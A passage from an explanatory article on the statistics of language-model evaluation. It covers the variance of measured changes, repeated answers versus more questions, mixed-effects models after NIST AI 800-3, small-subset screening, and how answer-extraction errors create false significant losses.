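Running the untouched model twice also shows whether repeated answers are worth buying. Let d₀ be the share of questions that flip between the two runs, and d the share that flip between the original and the changed model. If the two models are about equally inconsistent and each gives K answers per question, the variance of the measured change is roughly

(d − d₀ + d₀/K) / n

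If d is 10% and d₀ is 6%, four answers per question reduce the variance from 0.10/n to 0.055/n. That is as good as having 1.8 times as many questions, but it requires four times as many answers. Spending the same money on new questions would cut the variance to a quarter. In Messing's MMLU experiment, too, repeating each question was the poorer use of the budget. Messing's better plan began with a 30-question pilot to find the sources of variance.

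Repeated answers are the better choice in two situations. The first is when the team has run out of questions, which happens quickly with the 198 in GPQA Diamond. The second is when the claim concerns only the fixed benchmark and the team has already asked every question in it. In that second case, d − d₀ drops out, and only more answers can reduce the rest.

NIST treats this choice more generally in AI 800-3, its February 2026 report on benchmark and generalized accuracy, written by Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues. Its main proposal is to analyse marks with a *generalized linear mixed model*, a method that other sciences use routinely. In its simplest form, the method assumes that

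log( p / (1 − p) ) = ability of the model − difficulty of the question

where p is the chance of a correct answer. Software estimates all the abilities and difficulties together and treats the difficulties as draws from one bell curve. This resembles item response theory, but the purpose here is to get accurate error bars, not to choose questions.

NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the publication, compares the resulting intervals on GPQA Diamond. For generalized accuracy, the usual formula gives valid but wide intervals. Using several answers per question narrows them, and the mixed model narrows them further but requires more assumptions. For benchmark accuracy, the usual formula makes the intervals too wide.

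The statistical model also separates differences between questions from inconsistency on the same question. A group of models averaged roughly 83% on each of two tasks in the BIG-Bench Hard benchmark. On word problems about tables, the models were fairly consistent on each question, but some questions were much harder than others. On judging whether arguments are valid, the questions differed less in difficulty, and answers to the same question varied more. An evaluator with a fixed budget would therefore gain more from repeating the argument questions than the table questions, despite the similar average scores.

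The simple formula assumes that an intervention shifts ability equally on every question. If the intervention lowers performance only in biology, the team should add a term for how each model performs in each subject. Without that term, the estimate will average the loss over the whole test, and the interval may be too narrow.

### When a small subset is enough

Testing this way is expensive. With a 2-point margin and 20% of answers flipping, a team needs 3,100 answers from each model instead of 200, and reasoning models write thousands of tokens per answer. A team with thirty candidate settings can't test them all like this.

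A small subset is good at finding large losses. Suppose a team drops every candidate that loses 5 points or more on 200 shared questions. If 10% of answers flip between right and wrong, the team will wrongly drop a candidate with no true loss only about 1% of the time. If 15% flip, it will keep a candidate with a true loss of 10 points only about 3% of the time. Fifty outputs are also enough to expose a serious marking problem. If 20% of a model's outputs are unreadable, 99% of samples that size will contain at least four unreadable outputs.

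Vitenko worked in this order, trying settings on 200 questions and then on 400, before fixing one setting and testing it on new questions, because the top score in a screening round is usually partly luck. The screening questions came mostly from GSM8K, and the chosen setting later passed on GSM8K but failed on MATH-500, so a screen should include the kinds of questions that the team's claim will cover.

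Screening can't rank close candidates or show that a survivor is harmless. In the example with 200 questions, a candidate with a true loss of 3 points would survive about 80% of the time. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes an evaluation whose ranking changed when it grew from 36 samples to 500.

The cost objection has no force against saving outputs, counting parse failures, rescoring and reading flips. These steps need few or no new answers from the tested models, and more questions can't replace them. Suppose an intervention does no harm, but the extraction rule misses 2% of the original model's correct answers and 5% of the changed model's. If both models solve 80% of the questions, the expected false loss is 2.4 points. With 10% flips, a one-sided test at the 5% level reports a significant loss this often:

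| Questions | Chance of reporting a loss that does not exist |
|---|---|
| 200 | 28% |
| 1,319 (all of GSM8K) | 87% |
| 14,042 (all of MMLU) | practically 100% |

Messing found the same pattern for error from the choice of prompt and judge. As the number of questions grew, the usual 95% intervals contained the correct value less often, because they narrowed around an estimate that was still wrong. Rescoring 200 saved outputs would have taken very little effort and could have exposed the extraction error.
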